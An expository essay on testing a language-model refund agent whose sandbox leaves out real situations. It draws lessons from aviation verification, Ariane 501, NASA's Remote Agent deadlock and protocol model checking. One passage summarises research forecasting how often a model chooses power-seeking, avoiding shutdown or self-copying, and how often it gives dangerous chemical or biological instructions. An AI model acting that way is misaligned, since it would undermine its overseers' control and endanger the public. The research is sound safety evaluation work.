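A tester of a language-driven agent must first decide what counts as the same situation. No two long conversations are identical, so a tester who compares full transcripts will see nearly every one only once and estimate that nearly everything is still unseen. If the tester records only the order status, all five values will soon appear and the estimate of what remains unseen will be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to language-model outputs and groups them by form. It counts paraphrases as different outputs, so its figures are upper bounds on novelty. Its raw samples also come in batches, which again departs from independent sampling.

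Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect with data from body-worn motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, they got 78 states, and more of the data fell into states with few examples. When they divided the data more finely still, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They point out that merging states can only make coverage look better than it is. The 95% comes from a very fine division of a small data set, so it is more useful as a warning that measured coverage depends on how states are defined than as a measurement of risk.

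The second difficulty remains even with a good definition, because the estimate covers only situations that the set-up functions, the simulated customer and the tools can produce. Böhme states the same limit for fuzzing, where all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Suppose a team runs each of the 60 refund tests twice. No state then occurs exactly once, so the estimate of unseen situations is 0%, even though the shop has 1,860 situations that the sandbox cannot produce.

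### Cases outside the schema

Let q be the share of real cases that fall outside the schema. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside:

failure rate = (1 − q) × inside rate + q × outside rate

Sandbox tests put an upper limit only on the inside rate. Suppose 300 clean runs, properly sampled from the inside cases, put that limit at 1%, and q is 5%, close to the share in the refund example when each missing fact holds in 1% of cases. The tests don't rule out an outside rate of 100%, so the total failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

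| Clean sandbox runs | Limit on inside rate | Total if outside cases fail no more often | Total if every outside case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Running a hundred times more tests lowers the worst case by less than one percentage point. The total limit cannot fall below q, however many runs the agent passes.

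Littlewood and Strigini describe the same calculation for engineering assumptions in general. An engineer estimates the probability that an assumption holds and, to be safe, counts every violation as a failure. Pal and colleagues similarly split a model's accuracy between states with enough data and states without.

Counting every outside case as a failure is deliberately harsh. An agent that finds a customer's account closed may treat it like any other tool error and ask for another account. Language models often cope with situations that nobody prepared them for, so the true total may be much nearer 1% than 5.95%. But the tests contain no such cases, so evidence for a lower total has to come from outside the sandbox. Double refunds are an exception if the payment tool blocks them, because their rate is then zero whatever q is.

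Analysts often correct for unrepresentative tests by reweighting the results. Suppose premium customers make up 10% of the tests but 40% of the shop's cases. Multiplying each premium result by 0.40/0.10 = 4 and each standard result by 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67 makes the weighted results match the shop's mix. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If only 30 of 300 clean runs involved premium customers, the failure rate for that group could still be 9.5%.

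Reweighting test results cannot correct for a condition that never occurred in the tests. If a colleague edits the record in 1% of real cases but in none of the tests, the weight for those cases would be 0.01/0, which is undefined. However the analyst weights the existing runs, the share with edited records stays at zero.

The value of q has to come from the live system as well, for example by replaying deployment data and counting the cases that the sandbox cannot reproduce. This count may still be too low, because some of those cases can look ordinary in the logs. This happens if the shop's logs don't record that a refund policy changed after someone wrote the agent's instructions.

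### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

For queries from the same distribution as the tested ones, sampling can also give information about failures too rare to appear in the tests. A test set may hold a thousand queries while a deployed model receives billions, so a behaviour can be absent from the tests and still occur every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use tests that produced no failures. A query that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one in one of every thousand further attempts. This fraction is the query's elicitation probability, which can be measured by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific answer, calculated directly from the model's word probabilities.

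The forecast uses the riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries. In a set of 1,000, the top score is one that about one query in 1,000 reaches, the second is one that about two in 1,000 reach, and so on. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries reaching a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that one query in 100,000 would reach.

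From this they forecast the risk of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen danger level, and the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment. This last chance can be high even when no query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 conversations has a one-in-100,000 chance of a double refund, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Their largest experiment covered requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, they report 86%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average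 error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 on the same scale). It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

A second experiment is closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would need a forecast. The model called no tools, and they caution that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

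All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users put models to new uses.

The assumption fails for the refund agent when a live conversation includes an event that the sandbox schema doesn't cover. Suppose the chance of a double refund is at most 0.1% in every sandbox conversation, but 50% when a colleague edits the record midway, which happens in 1% of live conversations. The sandbox forecast would be at most one double refund per 1,000 conversations, but the shop could expect about six. Nobody could detect this from the line through the ten highest scores, because none of the ten involved an edit.

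Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast on live queries, which would make it less vulnerable to such shifts. This is straightforward for a chatbot, because a developer can send the model the same question a hundred times. A refund agent's actions move money, so a team cannot repeat a live case a hundred times to see how often it goes wrong. The team would first have to rebuild the case in a sandbox, and the rebuilt case would again contain only the variables that the sandbox has fields for.

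## How aerospace verification handles what its models leave out

Aircraft developers also work with simulations that vary only the conditions someone built into them, and they can't test long enough to demonstrate the low failure rates required in aviation. To compensate, they trace each test to a written requirement, leave margins for physical effects missing from the model, introduce real equipment step by step, and restrict the conditions in which the aircraft may fly.

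### Requirements first, then code coverage

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Under it, developers list what the software must do, write tests for each requirement, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests executed, which is called structural coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this process for the previous edition, DO-178B, which has the same order of work.

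Testers write tests from the requirements first because testers who derive the expected results from the code tend to accept whatever the code does. Measuring coverage afterwards reveals any code that those tests never ran. The cause may be a missing test, a behaviour nobody wrote down as a requirement, or a function nobody intended.

The measurement must be stricter when a failure could cause more harm. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

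Suppose a conventional program approves a refund if a parcel arrives late or damaged.

| Test | Late | Damaged | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in lateness and have different outcomes, so lateness affects the outcome on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for damage, so the three tests together achieve MC/DC. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy level B, but the program would also pass them if the programmer had forgotten to check for damage. One test with both conditions true and one with both false would give each condition both values, but the program would still pass if the programmer had written "and" instead of "or".

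MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues count two decisions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five avionics units. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

Suppose the requirements mention late parcels but not damaged ones, so the testers write only tests 1 and 3. The MC/DC analysis shows that the damage condition is untested, and the team has to add the requirement or remove the code. Suppose instead that the program should refuse a refund if a colleague has already issued one, but nobody wrote that requirement. The programmer then has no reason to write a condition for it, so tests 1 to 3 still achieve 100% MC/DC. The analysis can't find a rule that is missing from both the requirements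 and the code.

The standard also calls for robustness tests, which give the software abnormal inputs, such as values outside the specified range. For the refund program, a tester might enter a negative amount or an order number that doesn't exist. These tests cover bad values only for inputs the program has, so they don't help with the colleague's refund, which the program has no input for.

Structural coverage is nearly useless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. A team could still measure coverage of an agent's harness and tools, which are ordinary programs, but a single message would count as full coverage of the language model.

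### Margins for effects that nobody modelled

A flight controller measures the aircraft's motion, compares it with the intended motion, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its designers use a simplified mathematical model of the aircraft, which may leave out wing bending or a short delay in the electronics. A delay can be dangerous because late corrections can amplify an oscillation instead of damping it.

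Designers protect against such effects with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's corrections could grow before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much further the corrections could lag before that happened, expressed as an angle where 360 degrees is a full cycle of oscillation. Common targets are a gain margin of a factor of two and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

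A more general test allows for any error up to a given size. The designers write the real aircraft as the model multiplied by (1 + error) and set an upper limit W(ω) on the size of the error at each frequency ω. They also calculate the closed-loop response T(ω), which is how strongly the controlled aircraft follows a command at that frequency. If the controller keeps the model stable, and the errors do not themselves add unstable behaviour, it also keeps every aircraft within the error limit stable as long as

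|W(ω)| × |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

The product limits how much a disturbance can grow on one trip around the loop through the unmodelled part. If the product is below 1, the disturbance comes back smaller each time and dies out.

For example, suppose a drone corrects its height by climbing at 2 metres per second for each metre it is too low. Its closed-loop response is 2/√(ω² + 4). An unmodelled delay of d seconds causes a relative error of at most ωd. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the condition holds at every frequency:

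| Frequency ω (radians per second) | Error limit ωd | Closed-loop response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

At 10 radians per second, the limit allows the model to be wrong by 300%, but the drone hardly responds to commands that fast, so the error does no harm. The product can never exceed 2d, so the condition guarantees stability for delays of up to half a second. An exact calculation shows that this drone would tolerate delays of up to 0.79 seconds. The condition is more cautious because it covers every error within the limit, not just those caused by delay.

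The designers therefore only need to know how large the missing effect can be, not what it is, and they can often measure that on the real aircraft. There is no obvious equivalent for the refund agent. A colleague's edit can turn a correct refund into a wrong one by changing a single field from "no" to "yes", so omitting such an edit can't be justified by how small it is.

### Random variation of known quantities

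Rocket engineers know that thrust, mass and wind will differ from their nominal values, but not by how much on a given flight. They assign each quantity a probability distribution and simulate many flights with randomly drawn values, called dispersions. Hanson and Beard (2010) explain how to apply order statistics, the mathematics of ranked samples, to the results.

Suppose a launcher must stay within a load limit on 99.73% of flights, and the customer accepts a 10% chance of approving a launcher that falls short. The engineers then need 852 simulated flights without a violation, because 0.9973^852 is just under 0.10. This is the zero-failure bound at 90% confidence instead of 95%. To allow one violation, they need about 1,440 flights.

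Dispersions can reveal combinations that no test author would have chosen, such as weak thrust with a strong crosswind and a heavy payload. But the calculation assumes that the distributions and the simulation are accurate. If the simulation has no variable for fuel sloshing in the tank, none of the 852 simulated flights will include it.

### From the desktop simulator to the air

Real equipment can introduce effects that the developers didn't model. At Airbus, according to *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* by Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, testers first try the design on a desktop simulator and then simulate several aircraft systems together. After software integration tests, they move to a lab with real equipment, and finally to ground and flight tests.

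The A380's ground spoilers show why the later stages matter. These wing panels reduce lift after landing so that the wheels brake better, and they must not extend in flight. One version of the design allowed them to do so after a particular combination of pilot actions on an unusual flight path. Desktop tests missed the flaw because testers don't consider such flight paths at that stage, but testers later found it in the lab.

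Bochot and colleagues later searched the flawed design with a model checker. It found the scenario from the lab tests and a second one with a quite different flight path. They also proved that the corrected design meets the requirement, which took about 48 hours of computing. The proof doesn't cover sensor faults, computer resets or interactions between processors, because their model left these out. In a comparison on 135 detailed requirements for another aircraft, model checking found no more errors than the desktop tests and took two to three times as long.

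Flight tests also proceed in steps. A new aircraft first flies at moderate speeds and altitudes, and engineers compare its measured vibrations and loads with the model's predictions. They correct the model before approving a slightly higher speed. This works because dangers such as wing vibrations that grow with speed often show up in the measurements before they become critical. A shop could likewise raise its agent's refund limit from $20 to $50 after a trial period. This would limit the cost of mistakes, but a correct $20 refund doesn't show how close the agent came to making a wrong one.

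### Declared limits and runtime monitors

Test evidence supports an aircraft's safety only under the conditions tested, so developers declare an operating domain, the conditions in which a system should work. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company's submission to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described this domain, the network's training data and its test results. The FAA approved a way to show compliance for this function, which has low criticality because it only advises the pilot.

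A declared domain helps only if someone can tell when the aircraft leaves it. Instruments can detect this for limits on altitude and temperature. A shop might declare that its agent works only when no colleague edits the same order, but to enforce this, the shop would have to lock the order or check for changes before each refund.

Runtime monitors can enforce such limits during flight. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes how to do this for functions too complex to verify fully. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches to a simpler backup function when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. For instance, if a complex route planner steers towards a mountain, the backup can make the aircraft climb. Developers then need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly, but the planner can contain unforeseen errors.

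The monitor still depends on a measured quantity and a limit that someone chose, and it has to react early enough for the backup to work. It can therefore make up for unknown faults in the planner, but not for gaps in its own data, such as a mountain missing from its terrain map.

NASA's ICAROUS software for uncrewed aircraft monitors the distance to other aircraft and to the borders of permitted airspace, and changes course when necessary. NASA verified the core algorithms for both tasks, but errors can still arise when the modules interact. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled three of the components in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, but left out others, including the traffic monitor. They let the time to the next waypoint take any value, as in an over-approximation, rather than modelling the aircraft's motion in detail. They fixed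 the length of the flight plan, noting that the modules' logic doesn't fundamentally depend on it.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, go further and assume the environment could do anything. They argue that nobody can model the real world precisely, so they verify the program's choices instead of their effects, aiming to prove that it never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. A refund program that wrongly believes no one has issued a refund would pass this check and still pay twice. The method also needs a program whose beliefs and goals are written out explicitly, which a language model doesn't have.

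### Aviation's guidance on machine learning

Standards bodies have not finished adapting these practices to machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out the committee's concerns about existing standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development methods do not provide enough confidence on their own.

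The committee's main standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, covers the development and certification of aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE also plans to analyze what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and aims to finish by June 2027.

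The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers for companies that want to apply early. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, describe what EASA expects. Applicants must show that their data suit the intended operating domain and have no critical gaps. They must also test the model on independent data and give a quantifiable limit on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. Initially, EASA would accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and would not accept any in components at the two most critical development levels.

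The FAA instead develops its requirements through individual applications. It also starts with less critical functions and with models that don't change after deployment. Most language models that run agents fall outside EASA's initial scope because their developers train them partly with reinforcement learning.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

Investigators can use code and flight data to reconstruct how a fault got past these safeguards. But they can't tell from one case how often similar omissions cause failures, because nobody investigates the flights on which an omission did no harm.

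In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The program planned its own activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* explains why such a program is harder to test than one that follows commands from Earth. It has to respond to far more combinations of events without a human operator. Its parts also run concurrently, so the same inputs can lead to different sequences of steps, and a test that passed once may fail when repeated.

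In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they checked part of the program in 1997. They reduced the core of the Executive, the subsystem that carries out plans, from about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The model kept the table in which tasks reserve parts of the spacecraft so that, for example, one task can't turn off a camera that another needs. It left out most other details and limited the number of tasks. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

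The model checker then tried every order in which the modelled tasks could run. The versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each search took at most 20 seconds. The team found five errors, four of them concurrency errors and a fifth that only made the program run some code twice. All five were also in the real program, but the team hadn't proved that the model preserved every error in the code, so the search could have missed others.

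One of the errors involved a process that checks for inconsistencies between the table and the spacecraft's state. After checking the table, the process reads a counter to see whether anything new has happened. If not, it sleeps until the next signal. If a change occurs after it reads the counter but before it falls asleep, it misses the signal and stays asleep despite the change. The team suggested making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

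The flight team found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in the Remote Agent over 18 months. Testing included more than 300 hours on a system-level testbed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, after it had achieved 70% of its objectives, its Executive stopped responding.

Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had checked a counter and gone to sleep just after a signal arrived, exactly as in the 1997 error. This fault was in a part of the Executive written after the earlier check. By the evening, the flight team had found the cause and written a patch. The mission decided not to send it, because the team had not tested it enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. On the Friday, the Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives without the patch.

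Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the fault without talking to the flight team. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they resembled the error from 1997. A second group built a small model of them, and by Sunday a model checker had found the deadlock.

The testbeds ran the same program and could produce the same fault, but their tasks never happened to run in the order that triggered it. More tests might have found it, whereas the model checker covered every order. However, the 1997 model couldn't include code that hadn't been written yet. Even if the testbeds had matched the spacecraft exactly, 300 hours without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one per 100 hours, so a deadlock within 20 hours of flight was possible.

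The refund agent can make the same kind of mistake. It reads "refund issued: no", a colleague then issues the refund, and the agent acts on what it read earlier. A tester could check for this mistake, as the model checker did with the Executive, by letting a simulated colleague act at every possible point in the conversation.

### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran an alignment routine that produced meaningful results only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed the countdown to restart quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the developers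 kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that didn't exist.

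The backup was useless because both units ran the same program. Pecheur notes more generally that duplicates protect against worn or damaged hardware, but not against a design error they share. The developers had mostly prepared for random hardware faults, and the specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any error.

The developers had also identified seven variables that could cause a failed conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, because they believed that physical limits or large margins kept the values safe. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements and specification.

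Tests based on those requirements therefore did not have to include the new trajectory. The supplier tested the units under harsher environmental conditions than it expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested them with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. This could have been done on the ground, with a turntable for the rotation and simulated signals for the acceleration. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. A coverage report might not have revealed the gap, because any test that ran the alignment routine would also have executed the faulty conversion, but with smaller values.

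The second opportunity came when engineers simulated many complete flights, varying the launcher and the atmosphere and including equipment failures. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software modules replaced the two measuring units. No variation in wind or thrust could trigger the overflow, because these modules didn't run the faulty software. In sandbox terms, the overflow was an omitted state. The refund sandbox's payment stub hides faults in the real payment system in the same way.

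The original plan was to include the real units. The project dropped it in 1992 because the units had already passed their own qualification, the test signals were not precise enough, real equipment couldn't simulate failures, and the simulation ran at a different time step. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it was better to test the whole system together, even with some loss of accuracy. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight path, and the software failed in the same way.

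Making one part of the simulation more realistic had thus meant leaving out another. The board recommended testing with realistic input data and as much real equipment as technically feasible, and including trajectory data in both specifications and test requirements. It also recommended that developers identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives, and that reviewers from outside the project examine the arguments themselves rather than just confirm that someone had done the checks.

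## How protocol verification handles what its models leave out

A communication protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between machines. Protocol engineers can't predict what a network will do, but they have an advantage over rocket engineers because a machine on a network receives information about the rest of the world only through messages, and the rules for those messages are written down. Engineers can therefore check what happens when a machine in any state receives any known message, and they can let the modelled network lose, repeat or even forge messages at any time.

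### Why protocols suit finite models

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects connections to websites. Before a browser and a server exchange data, they agree on encryption keys through a fixed sequence of messages called the handshake. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, de Ruiter and Poll (2015) needed only eight kinds of message for their main tests of TLS servers. Their models of four server versions had 7, 8, 12 and 16 states, so the largest had only 128 combinations of a state and a message.

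A TLS server is also data-independent in one respect, since it encrypts a web page the same way whatever the page contains. The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 is more complicated, but *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes its core with seven types of state machine.

The written standards leave gaps. The Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages, yet the amendment that introduced WPA2 didn't define when a device should accept a message, according to the talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017). *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) notes that the TLS specification has no formal state machine either, so programmers have to infer the correct behaviour from the text. TLS also comes in several versions with different options, and each combination may require a different order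 of messages (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015, *A Messy State of the Union*). *Protocol state machines and session languages* (Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert) traces many security flaws to such overly complex or sloppily specified inputs.

### Messages that arrive without a rule

Suppose a shop's program sends "refund" to a payment provider and waits for "done". While waiting, it can send "cancel", and then it waits for "cancelled" instead. Once the provider has received "refund", it either pays and sends "done", or receives "cancel" and sends "cancelled".

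The shop's program has five states and can receive two messages, which makes ten combinations. The design has rules for two of them.

| Shop's state | "done" arrives | "cancelled" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | no rule, cannot happen | no rule, cannot happen |
| Waiting | refund paid | no rule, cannot happen |
| Cancelling | no rule, **can happen** | request cancelled |
| Paid | no rule, can happen if the network repeats a message | no rule, cannot happen |
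| Cancelled | no rule, cannot happen | no rule, can happen if the network repeats a message |

A model checker can fill in this table by exploring every combination of the shop's state, the provider's state and the messages in transit. In one run, the shop sends "cancel" just as the provider sends "done". The shop then receives "done" while it waits for "cancelled", and the provider receives "cancel" after it has paid. Neither program has a rule for the message it receives, a problem protocol engineers call an unspecified reception.

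The checker can find a missing rule using only the list of messages and the existing rules, without being given the right response. A designer then has to decide what the shop should do. But the checker can't detect that a message, such as "partly refunded", is missing from the list.

A conventional program that has no rule for a message may crash or ignore it, and a tester can often see that something went wrong. A language model will usually produce a plausible reply, so the missing rule is harder to notice. A tester could still look for missing rules without running the agent. For a refund procedure with five states and ten inputs, the tester can check whether the agent's instructions cover each of the 50 combinations.

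### Networks that lose and repeat messages

Two of the gaps in the table appear only if the network can repeat messages. To find them, engineers model the channel as a collection of messages in transit and add steps that delete, copy, delay or reorder messages. The checker explores runs with and without each fault. The modeled channel is therefore an over-approximation of any real network that has only these faults, and engineers don't have to estimate how often each one occurs. They usually limit the number of messages in transit to keep the model finite, so the checker can miss a failure that occurs only with more messages.

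If a channel can lose every message, no protocol can guarantee that a message ever arrives. Engineers who want to prove that a protocol makes progress therefore add an assumption, for example that a message eventually gets through if the sender keeps resending it.

Lost messages are a particular problem for payments. If the shop sends "refund" and gets no reply, either the request or the reply may have been lost. Sending the request again is right if the request was lost, but it pays the customer twice if only the reply was. The usual remedy is to number each request so that the provider can discard repeats. For this to work with a refund agent, a retry must carry the original number. If the agent's harness gives every tool call a new number, the provider will treat the retry as a second refund.

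### The attacker as the most general network

Models of security protocols need a more hostile environment, because someone may interfere on purpose. The standard model is the Dolev–Yao attacker. As Cremers and colleagues explain, this attacker controls the whole network, reads every message and can send any message to any machine. Traditionally, the one restriction is perfect cryptography, meaning that the attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key.

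An attacker who withholds or resends a message has the same effect as a network that loses or duplicates it. A secret that stays safe from the Dolev–Yao attacker is therefore also safe on any network that only loses, repeats or reorders messages.

The generality has limits because these models represent messages as algebraic terms, such as "this text, encrypted with that key", not as strings of bits. They therefore cannot represent a program crashing while it decodes a malformed packet. Some tools now combine symbolic models with tests of real code. Lenaerts (2026), in *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, applied a fuzzer that uses the Dolev–Yao framework to a real TLS library to look for errors in both the protocol's logic and memory management.

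The equivalent for a refund agent would be an environment in which customer messages, product descriptions and tool results can contain any text. This is easy to write down, but a prover can't work out what a language model will do in response to any given text. The Dolev–Yao model is useful because each participant follows a short list of rules, so a prover can work out what any message leads to.

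### What counts as correct when the specification is silent

Even if a protocol's design is sound, a program may not follow the protocol. Conformance testing can reveal this, but its results depend on how testers treat inputs that the specification doesn't mention.

ISO/IEC 9646, the international standard for protocol conformance testing, distinguishes malformed messages from inopportune ones, which are well formed but arrive when the protocol doesn't allow them. A test suite can include both, but the tester can judge the response only if the protocol's own standard specifies what the program should do. The verdict can also be "inconclusive", for instance if the program took a permitted path that the test wasn't meant to examine.

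The computer scientist Jan Tretmans gave a mathematical definition of conformance called ioco, for input-output conformance. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if

out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ) for every trace σ of s.

A trace is a sequence of inputs and outputs that the specification allows. The set "out(i after σ)" contains every output the implementation i might produce next after the trace σ, counting silence as an output. Suppose the specification allows the refund program to respond to a late parcel with either a refund or a voucher. A program that always offers a refund conforms, and so does one that chooses between the two at random. A program that sometimes does nothing fails, unless the specification also allows silence.

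Under ioco, the implementation must accept any input at any time, but the conformance condition applies only to traces of the specification. If the customer changes the delivery address in the middle of a refund and the specification has no rule for that, the resulting sequence isn't one of its traces, so the program may do anything from then on without failing the test.

A tester can avoid this by completing the specification first, for example by adding a rule that the program ignores all unexpected inputs, or that it rejects them and closes the connection. De Ruiter and Poll go further and consider any superfluous function in a security protocol dangerous. They recommend removing it even if no one can show that it causes harm.

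None of these conventions suits a refund agent very well. An agent that ignored everything unexpected would be of little use, since handling unforeseen requests is one reason to use a language model. Allowing any behavior in those cases would permit a double refund. A team could instead write a few rules that apply in every situation, such as "never refund an order twice", and leave the rest of the agent's behavior unspecified.

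### Learning a state machine from running software

If nobody has a formal model of a program, software can build one by experiment. De Ruiter and Poll used a library called LearnLib to do this for TLS implementations, treating each one as a black box. The learner sends a sequence of messages, records the responses, resets the connection and tries another. It groups sequences that seem to lead to the same later behaviour into one state of a hypothetical state machine. A separate program, the test harness, turns each of the learner's symbols, such as "Finished", into an actual encrypted message.

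The learner then tests its hypothesis with the W-method, allowing for as many extra states as the tester chooses. If a test produces an unexpected response, the learner revises the hypothesis and repeats the process. Otherwise it accepts the model, which could still be wrong if the implementation has more extra states than the tester allowed for. For version 3.3.8 of the GnuTLS library, the learner needed 1,370 queries to build its hypotheses and 5,613 to test them, and the whole process took 45 minutes.

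De Ruiter and Poll stopped extending a message sequence once the TLS connection had closed, because every further message gets the same answer. In a comparison on a later version of GnuTLS, this reduced the number of testing queries by a factor of more than 15.

"Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations" analysed nine implementations and found new security flaws in three. The model of GnuTLS 3.3.8 had 12 states, more than the researchers expected. If a heartbeat request, which normally keeps a connection alive, arrived before the handshake had finished, it moved the server into a second copy of the handshake. The server then continued normally until the last step, where it reported an internal error. This happened because the heartbeat request emptied the buffer in which the server stored handshake messages for later verification. In version 3.3.12, the extra copy was gone and the model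 had seven states.

The learner's list of messages did not represent the buffer, but the learner could still detect the buffer's effect because it appeared within a few messages. It would have missed a buffer that caused trouble only after a thousand heartbeats. The learner also varied only the order of messages, not their contents, so each symbol stood for one concrete form of a message. De Ruiter and Poll describe testing the contents as a separate task that exercises different code.

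Ten years later, Maehren and colleagues applied the method to live servers. They started with 7,337 web domains and obtained 1,304 models, using up to 60 kinds of message. Two domains had flaws that could expose encrypted data, and another flaw let 11 domains accept a handshake without properly verifying its history. Maehren and colleagues stress that which flaws a learner can find depends heavily on its list of messages, but a longer list makes learning slower.

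Live servers were also harder to learn because they didn't always give the same answer. A website may distribute connections among machines running different software, or a slow reply may look like no reply. When answers differed, Maehren and colleagues repeated the query seven times and kept the most frequent one. This makes sense if the variation comes from the network, but for a refund agent it could hide the behaviour that matters. If an agent pays twice in 10% of attempts and correctly in the rest, seven attempts have a 52% chance of including at least one double payment, but only a 0.3% chance of producing double payment as the most frequent outcome.

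### The Wi-Fi handshake and the missing key installation

WPA2 shows that a protocol can have a serious flaw even when its security proof is correct. When a laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. Both sides derive a session key from a shared secret and two random numbers. Deriving the key and installing it are separate steps, and a device can encrypt with the key only after installing it.

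The encryption combines the key with a counter that increases with every packet. Security depends on never using the same counter value twice with the same key. Installing the session key sets the counter to zero.

In 2005, researchers analysed the handshake formally and concluded that the session key stays secret. Others proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make many devices repeat counter values, using what they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The standard allowed a device to receive the third handshake message more than once, and each time the device reinstalled the same key and reset the counter. Vanhoef first suspected the problem when he was looking at code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran again.

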